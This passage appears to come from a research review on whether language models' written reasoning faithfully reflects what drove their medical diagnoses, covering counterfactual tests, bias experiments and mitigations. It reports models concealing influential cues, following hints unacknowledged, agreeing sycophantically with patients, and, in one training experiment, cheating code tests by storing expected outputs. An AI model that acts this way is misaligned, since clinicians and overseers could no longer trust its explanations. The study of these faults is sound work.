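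comprehensiveness = average of |f(x) − f(x without r)|

sufficiency = average of |f(x) − f(r alone)|

It then computes both again for an equal number of random passages of the same length. If deleting the quoted passages shifts the prediction no more than deleting random ones, the quotations identify what mattered no better than random selection does. Because both formulas measure the size of the shift, they also detect effects too small to reverse a prediction. Between 16% and 19% of the models' quotations could not be located in the protocol, so there was no passage to delete.

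In a patient's case, the random passages should also be clinical findings. Deleting the patient's occupation is a weak comparison for deleting the mention of a swollen calf, because the calf finding would matter more to almost any doctor or model.

### Changing a finding to a realistic alternative

Deleting a phrase can leave an odd gap in the text, and the gap itself may affect the model's answer. A researcher can instead replace the finding with a different one, for example by changing "one calf is swollen" to "both calves are normal". This version reads naturally but tests something slightly different, because normal calves are modest evidence against a clot, while a case that doesn't mention the legs gives no evidence about them.

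Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, based their method on such alternative cases. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified of two candidates for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, it still chose the woman, now the other candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

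The method samples 50 responses to each version of a question, so it can compare how often the model gives each answer instead of comparing two single runs. For each concept it calculates two numbers. The causal effect is the distance between the answer probabilities p for the original question and p′ for the altered one:

causal effect = Σ p′(y) log (p′(y) / p(y)), summed over the possible answers y

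If there are several altered versions, the method averages over them. Suppose the model answers "pulmonary embolism" 90% of the time and "panic attack" 10% of the time, and that these change to 60% and 40% without the calf finding. The causal effect is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 with natural logarithms. A test that compared only the most common answers would record no effect, because embolism is the most common answer both times.

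The second number is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across its concepts. The score is high when the model often cites the concepts with large effects and rarely cites the others, so it depends on both faults that Luo separates.

On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals overlap heavily (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the ranking is uncertain. All three models are from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model.

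One question is about the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight and refuses fluids and food.

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and oriented on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

The patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answer of any concept in the case, and Claude never mentioned it. It could be a good reason, since the options include treatment in a psychiatric hospital, but a doctor reading the explanation would not know that it had influenced the answer. Claude mentioned the vital signs in every explanation, although they had little effect.

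For the medical questions, Matton and colleagues deleted concepts instead of changing their values, because they thought it was hard to say how a small change in a clinical value should affect the answer. The main advantage of realistic alternatives therefore remains untested on MedQA. Their other improvement, comparing many runs of each version, also applies to these questions and greatly reduces the noise problem.

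The method changes one concept at a time, so it doesn't solve the problem of overlapping evidence. Matton and colleagues note that it can fail when concepts are correlated and suggest changing several together. Overlap could have contributed to the ranking. A model with more medical knowledge may need fewer findings to reach a diagnosis, so deleting one finding would have less effect, and a correlation based on very small effects is unreliable. The researchers also found occasional errors in the altered questions, which GPT-4o wrote.

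### Separating the two routes to the answer

None of these changes to the case shows whether the calf finding affected the answer through the reasoning trace. To test this, a researcher can combine each version of the case with the trace written for the other version. The hypothetical figures below show how often a model then answers "pulmonary embolism".

| | Trace written from the full case | Trace written without the calf |
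|---|---|---|
| Case with the calf | 90% | 55% |
| Case without the calf | 85% | 40% |

Removing the calf from both the case and the trace lowers the share from 90% to 40%. Removing it from the case but keeping the original trace lowers the share only to 85%, while keeping the case and swapping the trace lowers it to 55%. Most of the calf's influence therefore passes through the trace, so a doctor who reads the trace sees most of what mattered. If the 85% and 55% were reversed, most of the influence would bypass the trace. The mixed versions are slightly unnatural because one trace discusses a calf that the case doesn't mention, and a model might respond to the mismatch.

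Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to measure the two routes without writing a new test for each task. With c for the case, r for the trace and a for the answer, they set out three requirements for a faithful trace:

- Sufficiency: the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(a | r) is low.
- Completeness: once we know the trace, the case tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so the conditional mutual information I(c; a | r) is close to zero.
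- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

In the constructed case, a trace that omits the triage note is incomplete if the note still pushes the answer towards "panic attack". If a model gives the same answer to every case, any trace is trivially complete, because the case can't add any information about the answer.

Jia and colleagues approximate these quantities inside the model. One pair of measures uses masks, which stop the model from drawing on part of the text when it writes the answer. Masking the case gives p(a | r), and masking the trace gives p(a | c). The distance of each from the unmasked distribution p(a | c, r) indicates how much the answer relied on the masked part. Another pair uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token. The share of the total sensitivity that falls on the case indicates how much the answer depends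 directly on the case, and the share that falls on the trace indicates how much it depends on the written reasoning.

One validation test compared two open reasoning models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen as more faithful, but the measure that masks the trace rated DeepSeek higher, contrary to the judges. Masking the case had a different problem. When it was tested on a model trained to repair code, the result depended heavily on how certain the model was of its answer.

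Comparing two models is a weak validation, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time. Still, trace removal ranked them incorrectly, which is a useful warning because deleting the trace and measuring how much the answer changes is the most obvious way to test whether a model needs it. The gradient measures avoided that error, but they require access to the model's weights. A hospital that uses a closed model through its provider's interface can't compute them and has to rely on changes to the case.

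## Contradictions between reasoning and answer, and agreement that misleads

Removal tests take many extra runs. Open contradictions between a trace and its answer take less work to find, because a single response contains both. A response in which the trace and answer agree is much harder to interpret.

### Finding the diagnosis that a trace supports

To count contradictions over many cases, a researcher first has to decide which diagnosis each trace supports. A clinician or another model can read the trace with the final answer hidden and name the diagnosis. The researcher can also search the trace for phrases used to state a choice, such as "let's go with", and take the diagnosis that follows the last such phrase. In a few tasks, software can apply fixed rules to the intermediate answers to reach a conclusion.

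The researcher then decides which names count as the same diagnosis and compares the result with the final answer. "PE" and "pulmonary embolism" clearly match, but "blood clot" might not. The methods can also give different results. If a trace contains a good argument for an embolism, followed by doubts and finally "let's go with panic attack", a reader might name the embolism while a search returns the panic attack.

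### Ratings that don't follow from the model's own answers

In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied fixed rules in LogiMed-RoB, a benchmark about grading clinical trials rather than diagnosing patients. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews evidence, has a tool for judging whether flaws in a trial may have distorted its result. The tool has 22 questions, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Rules turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk in each of five domains.

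Ten models answered the questions for 626 trial results and also rated each domain directly. A mismatch is a direct rating that differs from the one the rules give for the model's own answers. The counts below are the published mismatch rates multiplied by the number of ratings.

| Model | Mismatched ratings | Mismatch rate | Trial results with all five ratings matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 343 of 2,769 | 12.4% | 46.8% |
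| DeepSeek V3.2 | 626 of 3,129 | 20.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 642 of 3,089 | 20.8% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 668 of 3,129 | 21.3% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,247 of 3,125 | 39.9% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1,516 of 3,119 | 48.6% | 3.0% |

Huang and colleagues stress that Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the rules for skipping questions 98.9% of the time but was consistent from start to finish on only 45.1% of trial results, which they call a catastrophic compounding of errors. Much of the drop comes from requiring every step to match. Multiplying Gemini's match rates for the five domains gives 47%, almost exactly the share of results where all five ratings matched. The domain on departures from the planned treatment matched only 58.5% of the time, and multiplying the other four rates gives 81%.

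A low rate in one domain across most models may mean that the domain's rules are hard to follow, but a mistake in how the researchers encoded those rules could also cause it. Their scoring is stricter than the tool in at least one place. Gemini found some concerns in four domains of a trial and rated the trial high risk overall, which the benchmark counted as an error. Yet Huang and colleagues' description of the tool allows a worse overall rating when several domains raise concerns.

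They also report that strong models often give the right rating when their own answers imply a wrong one. The published counts can't all be correct. For GPT-5.1, they list 1,219 cases in which either the rating the model gave or the one its answers implied was right, but not both, so the two must have differed at least that often. But the mismatch rate allows only about 668 differences. The same conflict appears for all ten models.

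The mismatches do show that a model can list findings and then give a rating that doesn't follow from them under the benchmark's rules. Measuring this in diagnosis would be harder, because no set of rules determines which answer follows from a swollen calf, a long flight and a history of panic attacks.

### Diagnoses stated in unfinished traces

Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026), in *MamaReason*, searched reasoning traces for phrases used to announce a choice. Their model, adapted from Google's open Gemma 4 31B, diagnosed 434 maternal and child-health cases and could use up to 3,000 tokens on its first attempt. They tested one version trained on worked examples and another trained further with rewards for clinical content. When the first attempt produced no usable answer, usually because the trace had reached the token limit, a second step made the model answer with the unfinished trace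 still in its input.

| | Worked examples only | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| No usable answer on the first attempt | 93 | 94 |
| Diagnosis already stated in the trace | 75 | 75 |
| Final answer gives the same diagnosis | 58 | 67 |

Not all of the remaining 17 and 8 cases are contradictions. The comparison ignored capitalization and punctuation but counted synonyms as mismatches, and in at least four of the 17, the search had picked up a fragment such as "the cause of the bleeding" instead of a diagnosis.

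Some changes were real, and not all were harmful. In one case, the trace ended with juvenile idiopathic arthritis, but the final answer was osteosarcoma, which was correct. A doctor would have received the right diagnosis with an argument for a different one. In another case, "postpartum hemorrhage due to coagulopathy" became just "postpartum hemorrhage" in the final answer. The automatic grader rejected this because it left out the clotting disorder, which would affect treatment.

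Another case shows why the last stated diagnosis may not be the best supported one. A newborn had been slow to pass stool but was feeding well. In its trace, the model gave good reasons for meconium plug syndrome, a temporary blockage, then went back and forth between that and Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Its final answer, Hirschsprung disease, was wrong.

A final answer that repeats the trace is only weak evidence of good or faithful reasoning. The trace is part of the input, so the model can repeat the trace's last diagnosis whatever role the cited findings played. In the version with further training, the grader rejected 34 of the 75 diagnoses stated in the traces. Only 8 final answers differed from the trace, so at least 26 of the rejected diagnoses were repeated in the final answer. All these figures concern traces without a usable answer, so they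 don't show how often a finished trace contradicts its answer.

Human readers may not reliably detect contradictions between trace and answer either. Two clinicians judged whether the two were consistent in 35 selected cases. One flagged nine cases as inconsistent, and the other flagged only one, which was not among the nine. Their agreement was no better than chance (κ = −0.05), although kappa is unreliable when one rater flags only a single case.

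### Why answers can agree when reasons differ

Repeated runs, paraphrased questions and different models can produce the same answer without giving the same reasons. In the constructed case, a learned association between long flights and clots could produce "pulmonary embolism" in every run, while random token choices lead each trace to discuss different findings. A paraphrase still mentions the flight, so the association still favors the same answer. Two models may have learned the association from similar texts.

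Two accurate models also often agree because both are right. If each answers 80% of five-option questions correctly and they err independently, they will agree on about 65% of questions. Agreement will be higher if the same questions are easy for both.

Bolla and colleagues measured all three kinds of agreement on their 150 MedQA questions. They tested three paraphrases of each question, written by GPT-4o-mini, in addition to the ten repeat runs. To compare the reasoning from two runs, they converted each text into a vector representing its meaning and measured how closely the vectors aligned, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

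| Model | Same answer across runs | Similarity of reasoning | Overlap of cited concepts across runs | Same answer after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 96% | 0.84 | 0.07 | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 0.89 | 0.13 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92% | 0.66 | 0.11 | 86% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 86% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83% | 0.83 | 0.03 | 70% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 73% | 0.79 | 0.03 | 49% |

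Across all 15 pairs of models, answers agreed 81.2% of the time, but the overlap of cited concepts averaged only 0.088. Bolla and colleagues conclude that agreement between models can hide a lack of shared reasoning.

### Whether the reasons really differ

The overlap measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of concepts in both lists by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

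Suppose one model cites "calf swelling", "long flight" and "pleuritic pain", and another cites "leg oedema", "long flight" and "breathlessness". They share one of five distinct entries, so the index is 0.2. If the researcher treats "calf swelling" and "leg oedema" as the same concept, the models share two of four entries, and the index rises to 0.5.

Bolla and colleagues describe no step that merges synonyms, so they probably counted different names for one finding as different concepts. This would help explain why two runs of the same model had an average overlap of only about 0.07, slightly less than the 0.088 between different models. The low overlap between models therefore doesn't show that they rely on different reasons. The reasoning texts were also much more alike than the lists, although any two texts about the same patient will be fairly similar.

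*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much labelling alone can lower the overlap. GPT-5.4 converted written reasoning traces into graphs that link findings to the diagnoses they support or oppose. The overlap in clinical content was 0.43 when GPT-5.4 processed the same trace twice, and 0.125 when Claude Opus 4.7 did the second pass. Both figures are low partly because a category that is empty in both graphs scores zero. Still, two labellings of the same text overlapped little more than Bolla and colleagues' lists from different models.

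### Similar cases and similar reasoning

Patel mainly asked whether a model reasons similarly about similar patients, as experts are thought to do. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, each diagnosed 50 difficult published cases under three prompts, producing 750 reasoning traces. Graphs of these traces had an average similarity of 0.475 for clinically similar cases and 0.472 for dissimilar ones.

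This near-equality is weak evidence about clinical reasoning. In Patel's breakdown, about 89% of the similarity score came from the graphs' form, such as the mix of link types, and most of the rest came from counting two empty lists as identical. Shared findings and diagnoses contributed about 0.3%. When only content was compared, similar cases overlapped more (0.0021 versus 0.0006), but both values are close to zero.

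Synonyms don't explain those low values, because matching labels by meaning raised the overlap in findings between similar cases only from 0.002 to 0.003. But many of the groups of "similar" cases were as broad as an organ system, and two patients with different lung diseases may share few specific findings. Without traces from physicians on the same cases, we can't tell whether experts would score any higher.

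Patel claims only to have detected no reasoning pattern, using a measure of limited reliability. The study compares different patients, so it provides no evidence about whether a model would repeat its answer for the same patient. It does show that an overall similarity score can reflect a shared layout, so a hospital shouldn't treat such a score as a sign of dependable reasoning.

### When a model approves its own work

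In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) test "self-consistency" by having a model produce something with a specified property and then judge whether its output has that property. For example, the model writes a correct answer with a deliberately incomplete explanation, and then has to recognise that the explanation is incomplete. "Self-consistency" here does not mean agreement between repeated answers.

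One study compared ten models' self-consistency scores with how often each model reproduced physician-validated medical mistakes. Models with higher self-consistency made more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their MedQA accuracy (p = 0.036). On the study's scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a 0.1 increase in self-consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of a mistake.

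The association comes almost entirely from differences between models, and there were only ten models. Within a model, the medical concepts it handled more consistently were not detectably more prone to mistakes (coefficient 0.15, standard error 0.33). Leaving out the test with incomplete explanations also weakened the association substantially. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated self-consistency from a general tendency to answer "yes". A model with that tendency would approve its own output more often, including its mistakes.

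The finding is a reason not to rely on a model's approval of its own explanation. It doesn't show that a model becomes less reliable when its answers agree across runs, or which reasons affected an answer.

### Replacing the right option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models answer medical questions correctly by reasoning or by recognizing familiar patterns. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert confirmed that this was the only correct choice in 68 of them, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. All six models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, had to write out their reasoning.

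Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek's model got six of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Meta's Llama 26. These counts could include all the wrong answers or only the additional ones caused by the change. Either way, the results differ too much between models to support a single conclusion about all language models.

A model that works out the diagnosis before looking at the options should choose "none of the other answers" when that diagnosis isn't listed. Choosing another option suggests that the model relied partly on the list, but it may also have learned that "none of the other answers" is rarely correct in exams. Because the test compares only the chosen options, it can show that an answer isn't stable when the options change, but not whether the written reasoning for the original answer was faithful.

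Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, found a similar weakness in eight models, five of them reasoning models. They took each model's most frequent answer in five runs and used only questions that a group of models had all answered correctly. When they removed the right option, all the models often failed to choose "None of the above", and the non-reasoning models failed more often. When the prompt mentioned that possibility but didn't list it as an option, most models answered correctly less than 40% of the time. A majority answer across repeated runs therefore doesn't show that the model will still be right when the options change.

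### What disagreement can still reveal

Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning. In Bolla and colleagues' results, the two models whose answers varied most, OpenBioLLM and GLM, were also the least accurate. Wen and colleagues found that a model's answers were more robust to altered questions on benchmarks where its original accuracy was higher. Mancoridis and Hitzig also cite SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method for finding invented facts by sampling several responses and checking where they disagree.

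The first two results compare models or benchmarks, but a hospital needs to know whether disagreement identifies individual wrong answers. The figures below, for 100 hypothetical cases with ten runs each, show how disagreement between runs could help. A case is labelled "right" or "wrong" according to its most frequent answer.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All ten runs agree | 66 | 4 |
| At least one run differs | 14 | 16 |

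Sending the 30 cases with any disagreement to a doctor would catch 16 of the 20 errors. The model makes the other four errors in every run, so no disagreement flags them. If the triage note pushes every run towards "panic attack", asking ten times will produce the same wrong answer ten times. Detecting a bias this consistent requires a paired test, such as running the same case with and without the note.

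Different reasons aren't necessarily a fault either. In one part of LogiMed-RoB, models had to cite the sentences behind a rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the experts both judged that missing data posed a low risk to one trial's result. The experts cited a sentence about recruiting 256 patients, while Gemini cited two others, one of which said that the researchers had imputed the missing data. Because none of the cited sentences matched, the benchmark classed Gemini's rating as a "blind guess", even though imputation is plainly relevant to missing data.

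A low overlap score doesn't show whether two runs' reasons complement each other or conflict. If one run cites the swollen calf and another cites the flight, both explanations may be sound. But if one run treats the swollen calf as decisive and another dismisses it as a muscle strain, at least one of them is wrong, even if both answer "pulmonary embolism".

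## Where the biases come from and what reduces them

Paired tests can detect a bias, but they don't show how the model acquired it. The proposed causes are patterns in the text a model first learns from, later training that rewards agreement with the user, and the effect of an early guess on the rest of the reply.

### Patterns in the training text

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. If that text often links breathlessness and anxiety to panic attacks, the model learns the association. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of example instructions and replies.

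Earlier work had found stronger biases in fine-tuned models than in their pretrained versions, which suggested that fine-tuning was responsible. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping instruction data between two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on its own data and on the other's, and ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which vary details such as the order of the examples.

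They then scored every model on 32 biases, including anchoring and framing. Each score runs from −1 to 1 and compares the model's answers with and without a biasing element. In one anchoring question, the model chooses a budget allocation, and the biased version first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. A model's 32 scores form its profile. Models fine-tuned on the same instruction data should have similar profiles if that data determines the biases, and models that share a pretrained version should have similar profiles if pretraining does.

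| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |

Profiles from different pretrained models were 12% further apart than profiles from the same one, compared with 4% when grouped by instruction data. Pretraining therefore mattered more, but the groups still overlapped heavily. The silhouette score, which measures how clearly groups separate, was only 0.104 out of a maximum of 1. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

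"Pretraining" here includes model size and architecture as well as the training text, because OLMo and T5 differ in all three. Fine-tuning also affected the biases. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5 scored −0.03 before its original fine-tuning and 0.50 after. Itzhak and colleagues interpret such changes as fine-tuning bringing out a tendency the model already had from pretraining.

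The experiment used general scenarios, such as one about a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company, rather than medical decisions. None of the models was a reasoning model. The experiment also compared sets of instructions, so it provides little evidence about training on human preferences.

### Rewards for agreement and early commitment

In preference training, people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If they tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the model can earn a higher reward by agreeing with a mistaken user. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the usual training objective misses this because it scores each reply separately. If two patients describe the same symptoms, "panic attack" may look like a reasonable reply to the one who fears a panic attack, and "pulmonary embolism" to the one who fears a clot. The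 fault is visible only when someone compares the two replies.

Dietrich offers a similar explanation for the strong effect of authority in the radiology experiment. He told RSNA that training probably rewards models for following confident phrasing, so they treat it as a sign of correctness. That is plausible, but his experiment varied only the prompts, not the training.

The third cause operates while the model writes, when an early guess in the trace influences the later steps. When Zuo and colleagues lowered the temperature to make the choice of tokens less random, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B lost a further 13.3 percentage points of accuracy with a biased patient. They suggest that early commitment explains this drop.

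The drop in accuracy has a simpler explanation. Suppose the patient's belief leads a model to give the wrong option a probability of 50% and the correct one 35%. If the model samples its answer from these probabilities, it is right in 35% of runs, but if it always picks the likeliest option, it is never right. The drop shows that the conversation shifted the probabilities towards the patient's belief, but not that the model's own early guesses caused the shift. Deleting those guesses from the transcript before asking for the diagnosis would test that more directly.

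### Warnings and examples in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to warn the model about bias in the prompt. *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2025) tested an OpenAI model on ten clinical cases with and without the sentence "Please keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning". With the warning, the replies were 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often. Overall bias fell by only 6.9%, and none of the biases disappeared. If that figure is relative, a framing gap of 60 percentage points would shrink to about 56. The warning changed the wording far more than the decisions, so a doctor might trust the longer replies more without much reason to. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the warning would lead to more errors on straightforward cases.

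Schmidgall and colleagues tried three prompts on BiasMedQA. The first was a short warning about the specific bias, such as a reminder that recent cases should not overshadow the individual patient. The second showed the model an example of a biased wrong answer, and the third added an example of a correct one. The models replied with a single letter, so any gain reflects a changed decision.

*Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* found that the biasing sentences lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by an average of 17.8 percentage points. The warning restored 6.1 points, the single example 4.3 and the pair of examples 5.2. The pair of examples lowered Llama 2's average accuracy by 4.1 points, and PaLM 2 refused to answer nearly all the prompts that contained examples.

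Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that their prompts did not fully restore accuracy. But with two examples in the prompt, GPT-4 averaged 75.2% on the biased questions, higher than its 72.7% on the plain ones. One possible reason is that the biasing sentence always names a wrong option, so a model that learns to avoid the named option can rule it out. If GPT-4's errors on the plain questions were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would have chosen the named one about 9% of the time. Getting a third of those questions right after ruling that option out would raise its accuracy to about 76%. The examples may therefore have taught GPT-4 to reject every suggestion, which would do harm when a colleague is right. Testing the same prompts with correct suggestions and on plain questions would show whether they did.

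The same doubt applies to the strongest result for reasoning models. In *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases*, an instruction to counteract bias multiplied the odds of a biased response by 0.6 for both Llama and Qwen. Sample cases multiplied the odds by 0.1 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. If 30% of responses were initially biased, the instruction would lower that to about 20%, and the sample cases would lower it to about 4% for Llama and 10% for Qwen. These ratios cover only biased responses, so they don't show whether either method worsened performance on plain cases or affected the explanations.

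In the radiology experiment, one prompt told the models to identify and disregard misleading cues, and another gave an example of a biased wrong answer. The first raised accuracy by 5.6% on text questions and 15.8% on questions with images, and the second raised it by 4.0% and 24.9%. If these are percentage points averaged over the three kinds of cue, the prompts restored between a third and three-fifths of the lost accuracy. The prompts changed which answers the models chose, but again the gains are for biased questions only.

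Zuo and colleagues also compared three instructions in their simulated consultations. Telling the models to look for bias in what the patient said changed accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 7.8. Telling them to separate objective facts from subjective statements lowered accuracy in four of six models, by up to 7.0 points. Only the instruction to consider all relevant medical aspects, which doesn't mention bias, improved accuracy in all six, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. It may work by making the models more thorough. If so, it would also help with unbiased patients, but the comparison didn't include any. The models gave their final diagnosis as a letter, so here too the instructions changed decisions.

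### Rewriting the patient's account

A different approach is to change the text before the model diagnoses the patient. Singh and colleagues had each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical vignette, leaving out emotion, metaphor and worries about money or family. Each model then answered from its rewrite alone. The table gives average accuracy for the eleven models that could do this.

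| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| The same instruction plus step-by-step reasoning | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Facts extracted into a fixed form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Account rewritten as a clinical vignette | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

The instruction alone removed 14% of the gap, but only because the models did worse with the clinical voice. Adding step-by-step reasoning brought the reduction to 22% and raised accuracy for both kinds of voice. Rewriting halved the gap, raising accuracy by 3.9 points for the patient voices and lowering it by 1.2 points for the clinical voice. All these figures are based on the options the models chose, so the decisions changed, but the experiment did not examine whether the models' reasons were faithful.

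Singh and colleagues conclude that what a model reads matters more than how much it reasons. The comparison with direct answers supports rewriting, but the table doesn't show that rewriting works better than reasoning. Patients who speak in their own voice do about equally well with either method (58.6% and 58.7%). The gap between the patient and clinical voices is smaller with rewriting because the clinical voice scores 3 points lower than it does with reasoning. Rewriting followed by step-by-step reasoning might combine the benefits, but they did not test it.

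Part of the gain also comes from restoring the original exam question, which many of the patient accounts had rephrased. In the 207 cases where both patient accounts already contained the original wording, rewriting reduced the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 in the others.

The models also added false details to their rewrites. Of the rewritten patient accounts, 34% gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, and half of those ages were wrong by eight years or more. The models added a vital sign, test result or dose that was not in the account to 29% of rewrites of the socioeconomic voice and 19% of rewrites of the cultural voice. Each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the patient's own words visible to the clinician.

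The fixed form avoids free prose but loses more facts, and it lowered accuracy for every voice. OpenBioLLM-8B, the twelfth model, often failed to produce a usable answer after rewriting, and its accuracy fell by 37.9 points.

Rewriting helps oversight because the second step doesn't receive the original account, so the patient's manner of speaking can affect the answer only through text that a doctor can inspect. But rewriting would not protect the model from the triage note in the constructed case. The instructions require the model to keep the patient's history, so "previous panic attacks" would stay in the rewrite. Removing the note would prevent anchoring on it, but would also discard relevant information.

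### Giving the diagnosis to a second model

Zuo and colleagues had one model interview the patient and OpenAI's o1-mini diagnose from the transcript. They compare this to the division in people between fast, intuitive thinking and slower deliberation. The loss in the table is the difference in accuracy between unbiased and biased patients, in percentage points.

| Interviewing model | Biased patient, same model diagnoses | Biased patient, o1-mini diagnoses | Loss, same model | Loss, o1-mini |
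|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8% | 75.5% | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5% | 67.3% | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 35.5% | 65.8% | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 72.8% | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 67.2% | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0% | 63.7% | 39.0 | 14.8 |

Accuracy with a biased patient rose for every interviewer except GPT-4o. With unbiased patients, accuracy rose by 2.9 to 17.0 points. The final answer was only a letter, so the experiment shows that the second model changed decisions but provides no evidence about explanations.

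Zuo and colleagues report that the system recovered up to 139% of the accuracy lost to bias. That figure includes gains from o1-mini's greater general accuracy, which are not resistance to bias. The size of the loss is a better measure. On average, it fell from 20.3 to 11.2 points, but it hardly changed for Gemini 1.5 Pro and grew for GPT-4o.

The design also doesn't show that the improvement came from getting a second opinion. With biased patients, o1-mini working alone was more accurate than any of the pairs. Zuo and colleagues still prefer the two-stage system because they expect the other models to converse more fluently and cost less, but they didn't measure fluency. Having GPT-4o diagnose from GPT-3.5's transcripts would help show whether the benefit depends on using a reasoning model or just a stronger one.

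The reviewer inherits the interviewer's mistakes. If the interviewer never asks about the patient's legs, the reviewer can't consider the swollen calf. The transcript also includes the interviewer's replies, which may already lean towards the patient's belief.

### Training the answer to depend on the trace

Jia and colleagues try to make reasoning more faithful during reinforcement learning. In this training, a model writes a trace and an answer, a program checks the answer, and an update makes rewarded outputs more likely. Ordinary updates can also strengthen a route from the question to the answer that bypasses the trace.

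They tested four ways of weakening that route without changing the reward. One blocks the answer from drawing on the question during the update, and another blocks only the learning signal along that path. A third disturbs the model's internal representation of the question. The fourth, CoT Gradient, lets only the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. For a layer with inputs X, weights W and bias term b, it computes:

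Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

Here ⊙ is element-wise multiplication, and m is 1 for tokens in the trace and 0 for all others. The term sg(W) has the same value as W but counts as a constant when the software calculates the update. The output is therefore the usual XW + b, but only the trace's tokens contribute to the weight update.

Jia and colleagues tested these methods on arithmetic, code repair and mathematics, not on medical cases. In the arithmetic test, the prompt included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, a small Gemma model increasingly followed wrong guesses but rarely mentioned them. All four methods made the model mention the guess more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the guess was wrong. In the code test, models still learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs of the visible tests, but three of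 the methods made them reveal this in the trace much more often.

The mathematics test is the most relevant to faithfulness, because the training contained no hints. After training, Jia and colleagues added wrong hints to 1,000 problems. The model trained with CoT Gradient followed the hints about as often as the one with ordinary training, and was equally accurate on problems without hints. With ordinary training, the model acknowledged the hints less in its reasoning traces as training went on, whereas with CoT Gradient explicit acknowledgement stayed stable and implicit acknowledgement reached about 90%.

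The 90% figure needs some caution. In the arithmetic test, an implicit mention means only that the hinted number appears in the trace. If the same definition applies here, a trace that argues for the hinted answer without revealing where that answer came from would also count. Medical cases may also be harder, since a diagnosis can depend on many findings and a trace may not mention them all.

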